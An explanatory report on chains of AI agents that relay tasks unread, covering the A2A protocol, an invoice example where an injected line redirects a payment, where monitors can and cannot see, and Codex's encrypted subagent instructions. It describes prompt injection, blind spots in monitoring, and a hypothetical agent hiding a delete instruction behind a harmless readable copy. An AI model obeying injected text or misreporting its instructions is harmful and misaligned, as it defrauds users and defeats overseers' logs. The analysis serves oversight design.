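# Information flow and monitoring in chains of AI agents that relay tasks without reading them

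## How a task passes from agent to agent

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, calling other software and sending messages. Agents increasingly give work to other agents. A person gives one agent a task, that agent hands all or part of it to a second, and the second may hand part of it to a third. This sequence of agents is a delegation chain, and each handover is a hop. Agents in the middle of a chain often forward material that they have not read or cannot read. This saves computation and can protect private data, but it can also mean that no agent in the chain is able to notice when the material is harmful.

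*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work. An agent at the end of a chain may have the authority to spend money or delete records for someone it has never dealt with.

Suppose a company uses agents to pay its bills. A user asks an assistant, agent A, to pay a supplier's invoice and names the file. A delegates the job to a finance agent, B, which fetches the file from a shared folder and forwards it, unread, to a payment agent, C. C opens the invoice and makes the transfer. But someone has added a line to the file with instructions to use a different bank account. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in data so that an agent will follow it as an instruction. If C follows it, the money goes to a stranger, even though A and B did their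 jobs as assigned.

The invoice file is the payload, the content that travels along the chain. Its envelope holds the data a forwarding agent needs, such as the sender, receiver, task number, size and time. B is a relay, an agent or program in the middle of a chain that forwards content. It is a content-blind relay because it forwards the file without reading it, which it can do because it needs only the envelope.

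The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents, separates a message's content from its identifiers. In version 0.2.1 of its official specification, from 2025, the content goes in a list of "parts", while other fields identify the message, its task and the group of related tasks. The separation is not complete, because a free-form metadata field can hold anything. Credentials travel outside the message, in the headers of the web request.

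Each message in that format has a role field, which matters more in a chain than between two parties. The role is "user" if the message comes from the requesting side and "agent" if it comes from the side doing the work. When B passes the invoice to C, B is the requesting side, so C receives a message with the role "user" even though no human wrote it.

### With a planner and without one

In the more familiar arrangement, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task among subagents. An orchestrator handling the invoice might have one subagent find the file, another look up the supplier, and a third make the payment. The orchestrator holds the plan and receives the results. It may not read them closely, or at all, but it is an obvious place to add a check.

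Tomašev and colleagues call this hierarchical delegation and contrast it with delegation between peers. A chain of peers can work without a central planner, and *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to organise this. Agents can post tasks to a shared memory, called a "blackboard", from which any qualified agent can pick up work. They can negotiate or bid until they agree on a division of labour, which makes it hard for one bad agent to control the plan but takes many rounds of messages. Or they can pass the job along hop by hop, with each agent deciding which part to do itself and which agent gets the rest.

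Hop-by-hop delegation avoids the work of planning together, lets later decisions take account of earlier results, and allows separate organisations to keep running their own agents in their own way. The path from agent to agent may be fixed in advance or chosen along the way. According to Laws and colleagues, however, this design weakens the usual defences. A central system can pass all messages through one checkpoint, have a trusted party validate intermediate results, and keep a single log, but a hop-by-hop system has no obvious place to do any of these.

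### The hop-by-hop model, step by step

Laws and colleagues reduce these systems to a simple model in which agents take turns, one per step.

1. The user sends a task, $Q$, to a first agent. Every agent advertises a capability vector, a row of scores for a fixed set of abilities, and the user states which abilities the task needs. The agent with the most similar vector gets the task, so the user does not need a language model to choose.
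2. From then on, agent $i$ receives three things: the original task $Q$, all the work completed so far, $Q_c^{\text{all}}$, and the work that remains, $Q_r$. (The first agent has only $Q$, and all of it remains.)
3. The agent's language model splits the remaining work into a portion to do now and a portion to delegate, and picks the next agent. It makes the choice from the advertised capabilities of neighbouring agents and up to $k$ records of similar past tasks in the agent's own memory.
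4. The agent does its portion, adds the result $Q_c$ to the completed work, and forwards everything.
5. When an agent judges that nothing remains, it writes a final result $R$ and sends it straight to the user.

In symbols, with a superscript for the step at which an agent writes each item, agent $i$ performs the split

$$Q_r^{(i-1)} \rightarrow \left(Q_c^{(i)},\; Q_r^{(i)}\right)$$

and sends the next agent the message

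$$m_i = \left(Q,\; Q_c^{\text{all}},\; Q_r^{(i)}\right).$$

An agent may also decide that another is better suited and forward the task without doing any work, in which case $Q_c^{(i)} = \emptyset$.

The invoice task follows this pattern. A receives the request "pay this supplier's invoice", does none of the work, and sends B the request with "find the invoice and pay it" as the remaining work. B finds the file, adds "invoice found" to the record of completed work, and sends C the request, the record and the file, with "pay the attached invoice" as the remaining work. C pays the invoice and reports to the user. Under this model, A and B may never learn the outcome.

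Each agent sees only part of the chain. Laws and colleagues describe what an agent can see after an attacker has taken it over, and an honest agent in the same place has the same view. It sees who the other agents are and what they advertise, the user's original task, and the intermediate results that have reached it. It does not see the full map of connections between agents, other agents' memory or reasoning, or messages that pass between others. Agents late in the chain see more of the past than agents early in it, but only as their predecessors wrote it down. No agent sees the whole plan, because no whole plan exists at any point. The path is formed by a series of local decisions and is complete only once the last agent has acted.

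Every agent in this model reads what it receives, so the missing overview comes only from how the agents are arranged. A chain whose relays don't read the content has the same gap and loses more information. In the invoice chain, for example, B has received the file by any definition in the model but could not report what is in it.

An agent that reads a message may still pass it on without judging it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. For a present-day model, they suggest, this zone covers roughly every request that does not trigger a safety filter. A slight misunderstanding or a harm that depends on context can then travel far down a chain from A to B to C, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". This is an argument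 rather than a measurement, but it identifies a failure in agents that read messages, separate from the failure of relaying them unread.

### Four ways to hand content on

How much a relay, the next agent or a monitor can see depends heavily on the form the content travels in. A monitor is a person, program or model that watches messages or actions for unsafe or unwanted content. There are four basic forms.

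The simplest method is for B to copy the file verbatim into its message to C. Ordinary code can do this without the language model reading the file. The attacker's false line reaches C unchanged, and a monitor that reads the messages between B and C could find it there.

B could instead send C a file name or a link and let C fetch the document, which keeps messages small. A monitor on the connection can then read only the link, so it needs its own access to the folder to check the invoice. The file may also change between the time somebody checks it and the time C opens it. A2A supports sending either the file itself or a reference to it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the first stable version, in which the parts of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.

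A relay can also rewrite or summarise. This is the only one of the four forms that forces the relay's model to read, which is sometimes a safeguard. B might notice the odd line and flag it, or leave it out of the summary as irrelevant. But B might also follow it and write to C, "Pay this invoice into the following account." C would then have a plain instruction from the agent it normally works for, with no sign that the account number came from a line in a file. The model of Laws and colleagues mixes the forms within one message, where the original task $Q$ should arrive verbatim while each agent writes the remaining work $Q_r$ afresh for its successor.

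Finally, the sender can seal the content by encrypting it so that only the holder of a key can read it. If the sender seals the invoice for C, neither B nor a monitor between B and C can read it. The envelope has to stay readable so that B knows where to send the invoice.

A single chain can use several of these methods. In the invoice example, the first hop, from A to B, is by reference and the second, from B to C, is verbatim. Sealing prevents B from reading the task. Verbatim and by-reference forwarding allow B to read it but do not require it, so a change in B's instructions would be enough to make B read it.

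### What A2A keeps opaque

In writing about agent protocols, "opaque" usually describes the agents rather than their messages. This opacity of internals means that other agents cannot see an agent's memory, reasoning or tools, though they can read the messages it sends them. Opacity of content means that a party handling or watching a message cannot or does not read its payload.

A2A is the important case because so many companies have settled on it. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. By the count in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support it, and companies already run it in finance and supply chains. (The foundation is promoting its own project there,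 but it does name specific deployments, such as Huawei's phone assistant handing tasks to agents inside apps.)

The official A2A specification lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Under this principle, agents work together based on what they advertise and the messages they send one another, and they need not share their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. The principle covers only these internals, so it does not guarantee that a relay cannot read the messages.

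The specification requires encrypted web connections (HTTPS) in production, which protect a message from outsiders while it crosses one hop. The receiving machine then decrypts the message, so B holds the invoice in readable form whether or not B reads it. A2A's guidance for businesses warns developers that the parts of messages and results may contain sensitive data, and tells them to protect that data in storage too if their agents keep it. Two agents could still put an encrypted file inside a message part, but the secrecy would then come from their encryption, not from opaque execution.

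Because agents' internals are opaque to one another, an agent that delegates a task may not know which other agents receive its content. According to Ghumare, an agent that delegates over A2A gets a card describing the other agent, a task number, and the states the task passes through. The other agent doesn't have to disclose how it does the work, which can include delegating again. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may see its task go from "working" to "completed" without learning that C exists or that C received a file B had not opened.

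### Who could notice the false account number

Suppose B has access to the company's supplier records, including the account that received earlier payments, and C does not. The table goes through the chain in order.

| Who | Point in the chain | Has in view | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | before the first hop | the request, perhaps knowledge of the supplier | the file, unless the user opens it |
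| A | first hop (A to B) | the request and the file name | the file's contents, the supplier records |
| Monitor on the messages from A to B | first hop | the request and the file name | the same |
| B | second hop (B to C) | the envelope; could open the file and the records | the contents, because it does not read them |
| Monitor on the messages from B to C | second hop | the file, if B sends it unsealed | the supplier records, unless someone supplies them |
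| C | after the second hop | the file, including the false line | the supplier records |
| Monitor on C's actions | at the payment | the amount and the account number | the reason for the account number |

B, at the second hop, is best placed to catch the fraud. It can access both the invoice and the correct account number, so it would only have to open the file and compare them. C is the only agent that reads the line, and it is also the agent the line targets. The line would not look obviously wrong to C, because invoices normally state a bank account and suppliers do change banks. The user's original request would not help C much, since it names a supplier but no account.

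The last opportunity for a check is at the payment, where a monitor could compare the account number in C's payment order with the supplier records without reading the invoice. This would stop the fraud, but it would also block payment to an honest supplier who had just changed banks, and it would not catch harmful content that does not lead to a payment.

If C does become suspicious, it can say so. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in context, and then to challenge the delegator or ask a human. A2A has a task state for this, "input-required", which pauses the work until the requesting side, in this case B, replies. B can pass the question up to A, and A can put it to the user, who can ring the supplier. B can also answer alone, and because it has not opened the invoice, it could easily reply "use the details on the invoice".

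## Why agents pass on content they do not read

B could have caught the false account number, but its designer may have had good reasons to keep it from opening the file. A relay that leaves payloads alone is easier to replace and cheaper to run, it does not garble what it forwards, and it can keep one company's data away from another. (It also cannot follow an instruction hidden in a file it never reads.)

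### Information hiding

The first of these reasons comes from ordinary software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) proposes dividing a program into parts, or modules, according to a principle called information hiding. Each module hides a design decision from the others, which rely only on an interface that reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

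Parnas compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. In the first design, each processing step is a module, and every module depends on how the text is stored in memory, packed four characters to a unit. In the second, only one module depends on the storage format, and the others call its functions, for example to get a particular character of a particular word. Changing the packing requires changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas also expected separate teams to start work sooner under the second design, because they would only need to agree on function names and parameters instead of complicated tables.

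The invoice chain benefits in the same way. A relies only on B accepting payment tasks and reporting on them, so the company can replace B with another firm's agent without changing A or C. If C starts to require invoices as structured data instead of scanned pages, B goes on forwarding files as before. If B read every invoice, it might still keep working after the change, because a language model handles a new format better than a program from 1972 would, but its owner would have to test it.

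*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), written for the agent-software company LangChain, reports that many teams prefer separate agents because they are easier to update, evaluate and maintain. Different developers will also build many of the agents that have to work together, in which case a single all-purpose agent may not be possible. Fu-Hinthorn reports what builders prefer, and Parnas argues from a worked example, so neither measures the benefit.

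A relay built on a language model does less work when it leaves the payload unread. By contrast, Parnas warned that information hiding could make a program slower, because its modules would call one another more often.

### The cost of reading

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and whoever runs the model pays for each one. If a payload has $L$ tokens and an agent reads it at each of $n$ hops, the chain reads about $nL$ tokens. If only the last agent reads the payload and the others handle a reference of $r$ tokens, the total is

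$$L + (n-1)\,r.$$

Suppose the invoice comes with a contract and delivery notes, 20,000 tokens in all, and passes over five hops. Reading everything at every hop takes 100,000 tokens. If the file is read at only one hop and the other four handle a 50-token reference, the total is 20,200. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the cost falls from 30 cents to 6 cents, which saves about $2,400 over 10,000 invoices, though 24 cents is very little to spend on checking a large payment. The gap widens if each relay's model also copies the file out, since providers generally charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

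The space that reading takes up matters more. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and an orchestrator needs some of that space for the plan. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company Anthropic's account of its own product, describes a lead agent that saves its plan to external memory because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. Ten subagents each sending such an agent 15,000 tokens of raw findings would fill three quarters of that window. Ten summaries of 500 tokens would fill 2.5%.

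Filling the context window can also make the agent worse at its job. Fu-Hinthorn gave a single agent customer-service tasks along with tools and instructions from unrelated fields, such as pharmacy and car repair. The agent's score fell sharply when two or more of these fields were included. It ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but irrelevant documents also increased errors in 2026 tests of newer models.

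OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, recommends that the main agent concentrate on requirements, decisions and final outputs, and that subagents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output such as test logs. According to the guide, this avoids "context pollution", where noise buries useful information, and "context rot", where performance declines as a conversation fills with less relevant detail.

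Relaying content unread saves space in the orchestrator's context but does not necessarily reduce total token use. OpenAI's guide to running several agents through its API warns that adding subagents can increase token use. In Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats.

Instructions between agents can be too short. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave its subagents brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

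### What rewriting loses

A summary is a rewrite, and so is most of what an agent produces after reading a payload. Each rewrite can drop or change something. If each one keeps a share $f$ of the requirements, independently of the others, then a share $f^n$ survives $n$ rewrites. With $f = 0.95$ and five hops,

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77,$$

so a task that began with 20 requirements reaches the last agent with about 15. This is only an illustration. It assumes that every rewrite is equally damaging and that requirements disappear one at a time, and measurements contradict both assumptions.

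Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave chains of agents briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to write out the whole brief again in one of five formats. Each chain had six hops and ran on either a capable model (DeepSeek-v4-flash) or a very small one (Qwen2.5-1.5B).

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Every edit could be reversed, so a perfect model would recover the original. For example, a model might split a ledger by category and then merge it again. The test ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. Each model worked alone rather than handing documents to other agents, but the test measures the same risk from repeated rewriting.

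The table uses the share that survived the first step as $f$ and compares the formula's prediction with the result. A step is one hop in Zeng's test and one round trip in Laban and colleagues' test.

| Test | Kept after the first step | Steps | $f^n$ predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, capable model, key-value lines | 97% | 6 | 85% | 97% |
| Zeng, small model, prose with an instruction to be precise | 96% | 6 | 79% | 82% |
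| Zeng, small model, fixed form (JSON) | 80% | 6 | 26% | 75% |
| Laban and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 10 | 72% | 81% |
| Laban and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 10 | 55% | 73% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.4 | 94% | 10 | 56% | 72% |

The formula overstates the final loss in every row because the first step loses more information than the later ones. In Zeng's test, much of the loss came from converting the brief into a new format. The capable model then repeated the converted brief almost perfectly. When Zeng told the model to write prose, convey every fact and keep names and numbers exact, it lost nothing in six hops.

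That counts against blind relaying, since a capable agent that only has to repeat a message can apparently read it and still pass it on intact. But the agent has to be trying to repeat it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-ran an earlier game of telephone between agents without the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", and the meaning drifted faster. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, restrictive prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

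Agents in a working chain usually have to do more than repeat what they receive. The three models from Laban and colleagues in the table were among the best available in early 2026, and they lost 25% of document content on average. The four models that the researchers tested with tools to edit files and run code did slightly worse with the tools than without them, although the set-up was basic. Zeng suggests that severe losses occur when stages transform content, and cites *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Ao and colleagues also found that access to the source records improved the decisions of agents that were already making the best possible use of the reports they received.

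The other weak assumption is that requirements disappear independently. One omission can make everything else in a message useless, as *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found with mathematics problems. Models solved each problem in four stages, the first of which listed the quantities and the question. The open model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call. In a three-stage version, the model lost 36.5 points when the later stages couldn't see the problem. Telling the stage that wrote the list to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced this loss to 7.0 points. All 21 models in the study were fairly small, so the figures may not carry over to the largest ones, but sending the original along is a simple remedy.

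Chains can also lose information that no agent has understood yet. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents play small games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played one round each, leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. After eight rounds, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

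Most of the loss in performance came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Changing agents did not itself cause the loss, because a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent. Someone therefore has to keep the record, since agents further along the chain cannot consult it if an earlier agent has replaced it with a summary.

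In Anthropic's research system, subagents can store reports, code and other results outside the conversation and pass "lightweight references" to the coordinator. Anthropic recommends this to prevent distortion as results pass between agents and to save tokens, but it does not report the size of either effect.

Fu-Hinthorn tested a design in which a supervisor delegates customer requests to subagents but is the only agent allowed to answer the customer. Most of its performance problems came from the supervisor's paraphrasing. One fix was a tool called `forward_message`, which sends a subagent's answer to the customer word for word. Another was to remove the supervisor's routing messages from what the subagents saw. The fixes together improved performance by nearly 50%, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from forwarding.

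A supervisor with this tool can still read an answer before forwarding it. Fidelity depends on copying the answer without rewriting it, which a relay can do whether or not it reads the answer.

### Confidentiality between firms

A company that offers an agent to others may want to hide how it works. Suppose a specialist firm runs C and has spent years developing C's instructions, tools and methods for spotting duplicate bills. A customer who could see these could copy them or pass them to a rival. A2A's principle of opaque execution lets the firm sell the service without revealing the method. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to hide C's internals, but this gives it no reason to make the messages unreadable.

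The content may also be confidential. For example, B might be run by an outside firm that also works for the company's competitors. The invoices show what the company buys, from whom and at what discount, and some contain the home addresses of self-employed suppliers. B can forward the invoices without seeing any of this, because forwarding needs only the envelope. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a task that needs a lot of context exposes more private information, while one that needs little is easier to separate and give to a less trusted agent.

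Telling B not to read the invoices would protect the company only weakly, because the files would still be readable on B's machines, where an employee, an intruder or the next version of B could open them. If the company encrypted each file so that only C could read it, it would no longer have to trust B's operator with the contents. The envelope would still reveal which suppliers the company pays and how often.

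Some operators choose not to look at content they could read. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors its research agents' decision patterns and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. It reports that this helped it find the causes of failures and discover unexpected behaviour. Most of these problems were faults in how the agents worked, though, and this kind of monitoring could miss a fraudulent invoice passed along by agents that all behaved normally.

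Of these benefits, only secrecy from the relay requires that the relay be unable to read the file. B saves tokens and context as long as its model does not read the file, and it stays independent of the file format as long as it does not rely on the contents. A separate monitor could therefore read the invoice on its way from B to C while preserving most of the benefits of B not reading it. In the example, this would add one more reading of 20,000 tokens. If the file were sealed, the monitor would need a key.

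### Unsafe content behind the interface

The main objection to content-blind relaying is that an interface that hides irrelevant detail also hides unsafe content. B's designer left the account number out of B's view because B doesn't need it to forward a file. That works for nearly every invoice, but it fails badly when somebody has altered the number, because B can't see the change. An attacker can also look for the details that a chain's designers thought safe to ignore.

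In Parnas's indexing program, hiding the storage format does little harm because the module that hides it can also check that others use it properly. A call that breaks the module's rules triggers an error routine. The invoice chain has nothing that can make such a check, since B does not open the file and C lacks the supplier records. Under the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design that checks are better placed at the endpoints than along the way, C would do the checking and would need those records.

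Making every relay read the content would not be enough either. In a further test with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop and let the chains continue. The wrong name remained three hops later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the briefs contradicted it, so the agents had no way to correct it. The objection is strongest for relays like B, which has something to compare the invoice with.

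For the invoice, a narrow check would keep most of the benefits of blind relaying. Ordinary code at B could extract the account number, compare it with the supplier records and forward the file unchanged, without a language model reading it. The code would depend on the invoice format, so B would need an update whenever the format changed. The code also could not check a file that the company had sealed for C.

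## How relayed content becomes unreadable to people and monitors

Encryption is the most obvious reason B might not read the invoice, but there are others. In the weakest form, B could read the file but doesn't. In the strongest, the agents exchange numbers from inside their models, and there may be no text to read at any point. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest and shows who can read the invoice in each.

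| Form | Outsider on the network | B and its operator | C and its operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text that B leaves unread | yes | yes | yes |
| A link in place of the file | only with access to the folder | only with access to the folder | yes |
| Encryption between neighbours | no | yes | yes |
| Encryption from end to end | no | no | yes |
| Internal model states | no text to read | no text to read | C's model can use them, but its operator has no text |

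### Unread text and links

Leaving text unread does little harm to a later investigation as long as somebody keeps the text. Users of Hacker News, a programmers' forum, argued about this after OpenAI made the change to Codex described below. One doubted that people who run agents read everything the agents do anyway. Another replied that they do read the records when a run goes wrong, to find out which part of their instructions was unclear. In the invoice chain, an accountant could open B's records a week later, find the false account number and stop the next payment, though not this one.

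If B forwarded only a link, the file behind it might have changed by then. B can make such a change detectable by recording a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Ordinary code computes the hash, so B's model doesn't have to read the file. But a hash can only confirm that a file is the same one, so it can't be used to recover the invoice if the attacker deletes it after the payment.

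### Encryption between neighbours and from end to end

A2A requires encrypted web connections, but each encrypts a message for only one hop, so B's machine decrypts whatever it receives. Between hops, messages often wait in a queue, a program that holds them until the recipient is ready. *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, part of Amazon's guidance for AWS users, points out that connection encryption no longer protects a message once it reaches a queue.

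AWS recommends encrypting and signing the message itself, with separate keys for each "trust zone". The signature lets the recipient check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it, however many hops it has made. But everyone who holds a zone's key can open the message, so if B and C belong to the same zone, B can still read the invoice.

End-to-end encryption gives the key only to the sender and the final recipient. In a common version, the sender takes the payload $m$, a key $K$, a random number $n$ that it never reuses, and some data $a$ that has to stay readable, such as the envelope. It then computes the ciphertext, the scrambled form of the payload:

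$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_K(n, a, m).$$

B receives $c$, $n$ and $a$. It can read the task number in $a$ and forward the message, but it can't recover $m$. If B changes $a$ or $c$, decryption fails at C and C can reject the message. Sui's *Encryption*, the documentation for a messaging kit built on a blockchain, describes a system that uses this type of cipher, in which the relay only ever has ciphertext. The system is designed for group messaging in general, not specifically for agents.

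Some agent products now offer the same protection. According to the news site Claw Times, version 3.2.2 of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit gives messages between agents guarantees like those of the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a long-term key cannot use it to read old messages. Daniel Vaughan's *Noise Protocol Relay Channels in Codex CLI v0.141* (2026), a blog post, describes similar encryption for OpenAI's coding agent Codex when it runs commands on a remote machine, so that the relays in between cannot read or modify what they carry.

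Encryption protects a message only while it travels between sender and recipient. In November 2026, Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* described tests by Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute in which Meta's agent Muse retrieved Signal messages without breaking their encryption. On Android it read the notifications, and on a Mac it took screenshots of the conversations and extracted the text. This did not happen on an iPhone, and Meta said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Likewise, an intruder's program or a monitor installed by C's operator could read the invoice after C decrypts it, if the program had broad permissions on C's machine.

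### The Codex case

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a change into Codex's public code that encrypted messages between agents, which left its own customers unable to read them. A main agent in Codex can split a programming job among subagents, and its instructions to them used to appear as readable text in the logs on the developer's machine. The change replaced this text with ciphertext. *Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See* (2026) gives an example in which the old log entry reads "Review the authentication changes and report regressions", and the new one is an unreadable string.

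Codex combines an open-source program, which edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine, with models that run on OpenAI's servers. The program reaches the models through an interface called the Responses API.

1. On OpenAI's servers, the main agent's model writes an instruction for a subagent.
2. The Responses API encrypts the instruction and sends the ciphertext to the local program.
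3. The local program stores the ciphertext. It has no means of decrypting it.
4. When the local program starts the subagent, it sends the same ciphertext back to the API unchanged.
5. The API decrypts the instruction and gives the readable text to the subagent's model.
6. The subagent does the work, and its commands and file changes appear on the developer's machine as before.

The local program therefore relays instructions it can't read, even though it runs on the customer's own computer. OpenAI operates both ends and holds the key. Daniel Vaughan's *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026) points out that this isn't end-to-end encryption in the usual sense, because OpenAI can read the instructions. As of mid-July, OpenAI had not disclosed whether it kept readable copies for business customers.

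The encryption covers three operations: starting a subagent, sending it a message and giving it follow-up work. It applies only in MultiAgentV2, a newer system for running subagents. The older system still keeps readable text. The model largely determines which system a developer gets. Daniel Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (2026) reports that Codex version 0.144.4, released on 14 July, made the newer system mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, stayed on the older one.

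It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 uses the encrypted system. For a time it did so even when developers had switched encryption off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in July that OpenAI had apparently moved the model back to readable messages, but Vaughan still listed it as encrypted on 17 July. The Decoder also reported that some handovers failed because the content could not be decrypted, sometimes even when the main agent and the subagent used the same model.

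Suppose a subagent deletes a file it should have kept. The developer can still see when the subagent started, which commands it ran, which files it changed and what result it returned. But the instruction is missing, so the developer can't tell whether the main agent asked for the deletion or the subagent misread a sensible request. A person or a local checking program also can't review the instruction before the subagent acts on it.

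Codex already kept some content from its users by sending it to the local program only as ciphertext. This included the models' reasoning and the compressed record that OpenAI's servers make of a long conversation. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that a task message is different, because reasoning stays within one model while a task message directs another agent to act. This distinction seems right, and it is similar to the one in A2A's principle of opaque execution.

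Vaughan also calls the change a compliance problem, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. In his posts, Vaughan gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for those duties, but an amendment in force from 27 July has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Many Codex users would fall outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing software as such. A bank that has to explain what its agents did may still want the instructions.

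### Why OpenAI might have encrypted the instructions

OpenAI had not explained the change when The Decoder reported on it, so the suggested reasons are conjecture. The most common guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which one model is trained on the output of a stronger one. Instructions from a capable orchestrator would be useful training data for a competitor. Some Hacker News users added that OpenAI may have trained its agents by having them work together and rewarding good results. In that case the instructions would be a product of expensive training, and OpenAI might want to hide them for the same reasons it hides the models' reasoning.

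The Decoder considers privacy an equally plausible explanation. OpenAI's API already encrypts intermediate results so that customers can send them back in later requests, which means OpenAI doesn't have to store readable text on its servers. This explains why the local program carries the instruction, but not very well why the program can't read it, since a readable instruction could be sent back the same way, as it was before June.

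*Codex Is Still Open Source* mentions message integrity as another possibility, since encryption could prevent anyone from altering an instruction as it passes through the developer's machine. A signature would also do this while leaving the text readable. Of these guesses, distillation best explains why the customer can't read the text, but it hasn't been confirmed.

### The proposal for a readable copy

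Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI on 13 June to restore the readable record of tasks. His request, *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), is issue 28058 in Codex's public repository. Under his proposal, the subagent would still receive its instruction as ciphertext, but each message would also have a second field containing the task in readable form, and the local program would save that field in its history and traces.

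Codex would reject a message that left the second field empty. A limit of 8 KiB on the combined size would keep storage use down. Remizov also published a modified version of Codex with three settings: encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy, and plain text. Daniel Vaughan found the issue still open on 27 July, with no official answer.

Whether OpenAI could accept this proposal depends on why it encrypts the instructions. If it only wants to avoid storing readable text on its own servers, a copy on the customer's machine does no harm. If it wants to keep the instructions from competitors, the copy would defeat that purpose, because a competitor can also be a customer. Vaughan says the proposal preserves whatever protection OpenAI wants, but that can't be true in the second case.

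The readable copy would also have to match the encrypted message. In Vaughan's account, the main agent's model supplies both, and he describes no check that they agree. A model that made a mistake, or was manipulated by a prompt injection, could tell a subagent to delete a file while mentioning only a code review in the readable copy. The API could prevent this by generating the copy from the message text before encrypting it.

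In the meantime, developers can work around this by using Luna, or by running the agents as separate Codex sessions and passing instructions between them in a file. They can also tell the main agent to write down each task before delegating it, but Vaughan warns that the model may not always comply. Logging the message on the developer's machine doesn't help, because the text arrives encrypted. Developers can still log the task's name and a few other readable details.

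OpenAI's API now has a similar arrangement. The guide to its multi-agent feature, which was still in beta in November 2026, describes the messages between agents as encrypted and doesn't mention a readable copy. The feature works with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models, including Luna.

A customer's program can see a message's sender and recipient, the task's name and how much of the earlier conversation the subagent inherited. The guide's example names the task "agent_a", which wouldn't help an investigator much. The guide also shows an encrypted message from a subagent back to the main agent, so encryption isn't limited to instructions. The customer can still read the text that subagents write in their own turns and their calls to the customer's tools. But summaries of the models' reasoning, which might have revealed some of the encrypted content, are unavailable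 while the feature is on.

According to OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for a related interface, content passed between agents can be either plain text or encrypted. A subagent's task is a list of such pieces, so it could include a readable copy alongside the encrypted one, but that doesn't mean OpenAI supplies one.

### Messages made of internal model states

One Hacker News user suspected that some of OpenAI's encrypted blocks contain no text. The user first suspected this of the compressed records of long conversations, which seemed to preserve more than a written summary would, and thought OpenAI might do something similar with instructions to subagents. OpenAI's guide contains some evidence against the idea about instructions. It prints the standing directions that the API gives to every agent, which describe an incoming message as a type, a task name, a sender and a text payload.

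Agents can communicate without text, and research prototypes exist. A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, that also reflects the preceding text. The model uses the last layer's vector to choose the next token. This reduces thousands of numbers to a single token and loses most of the detail. An agent that sends its hidden states skips this step, and the receiving model takes the vectors directly as input.

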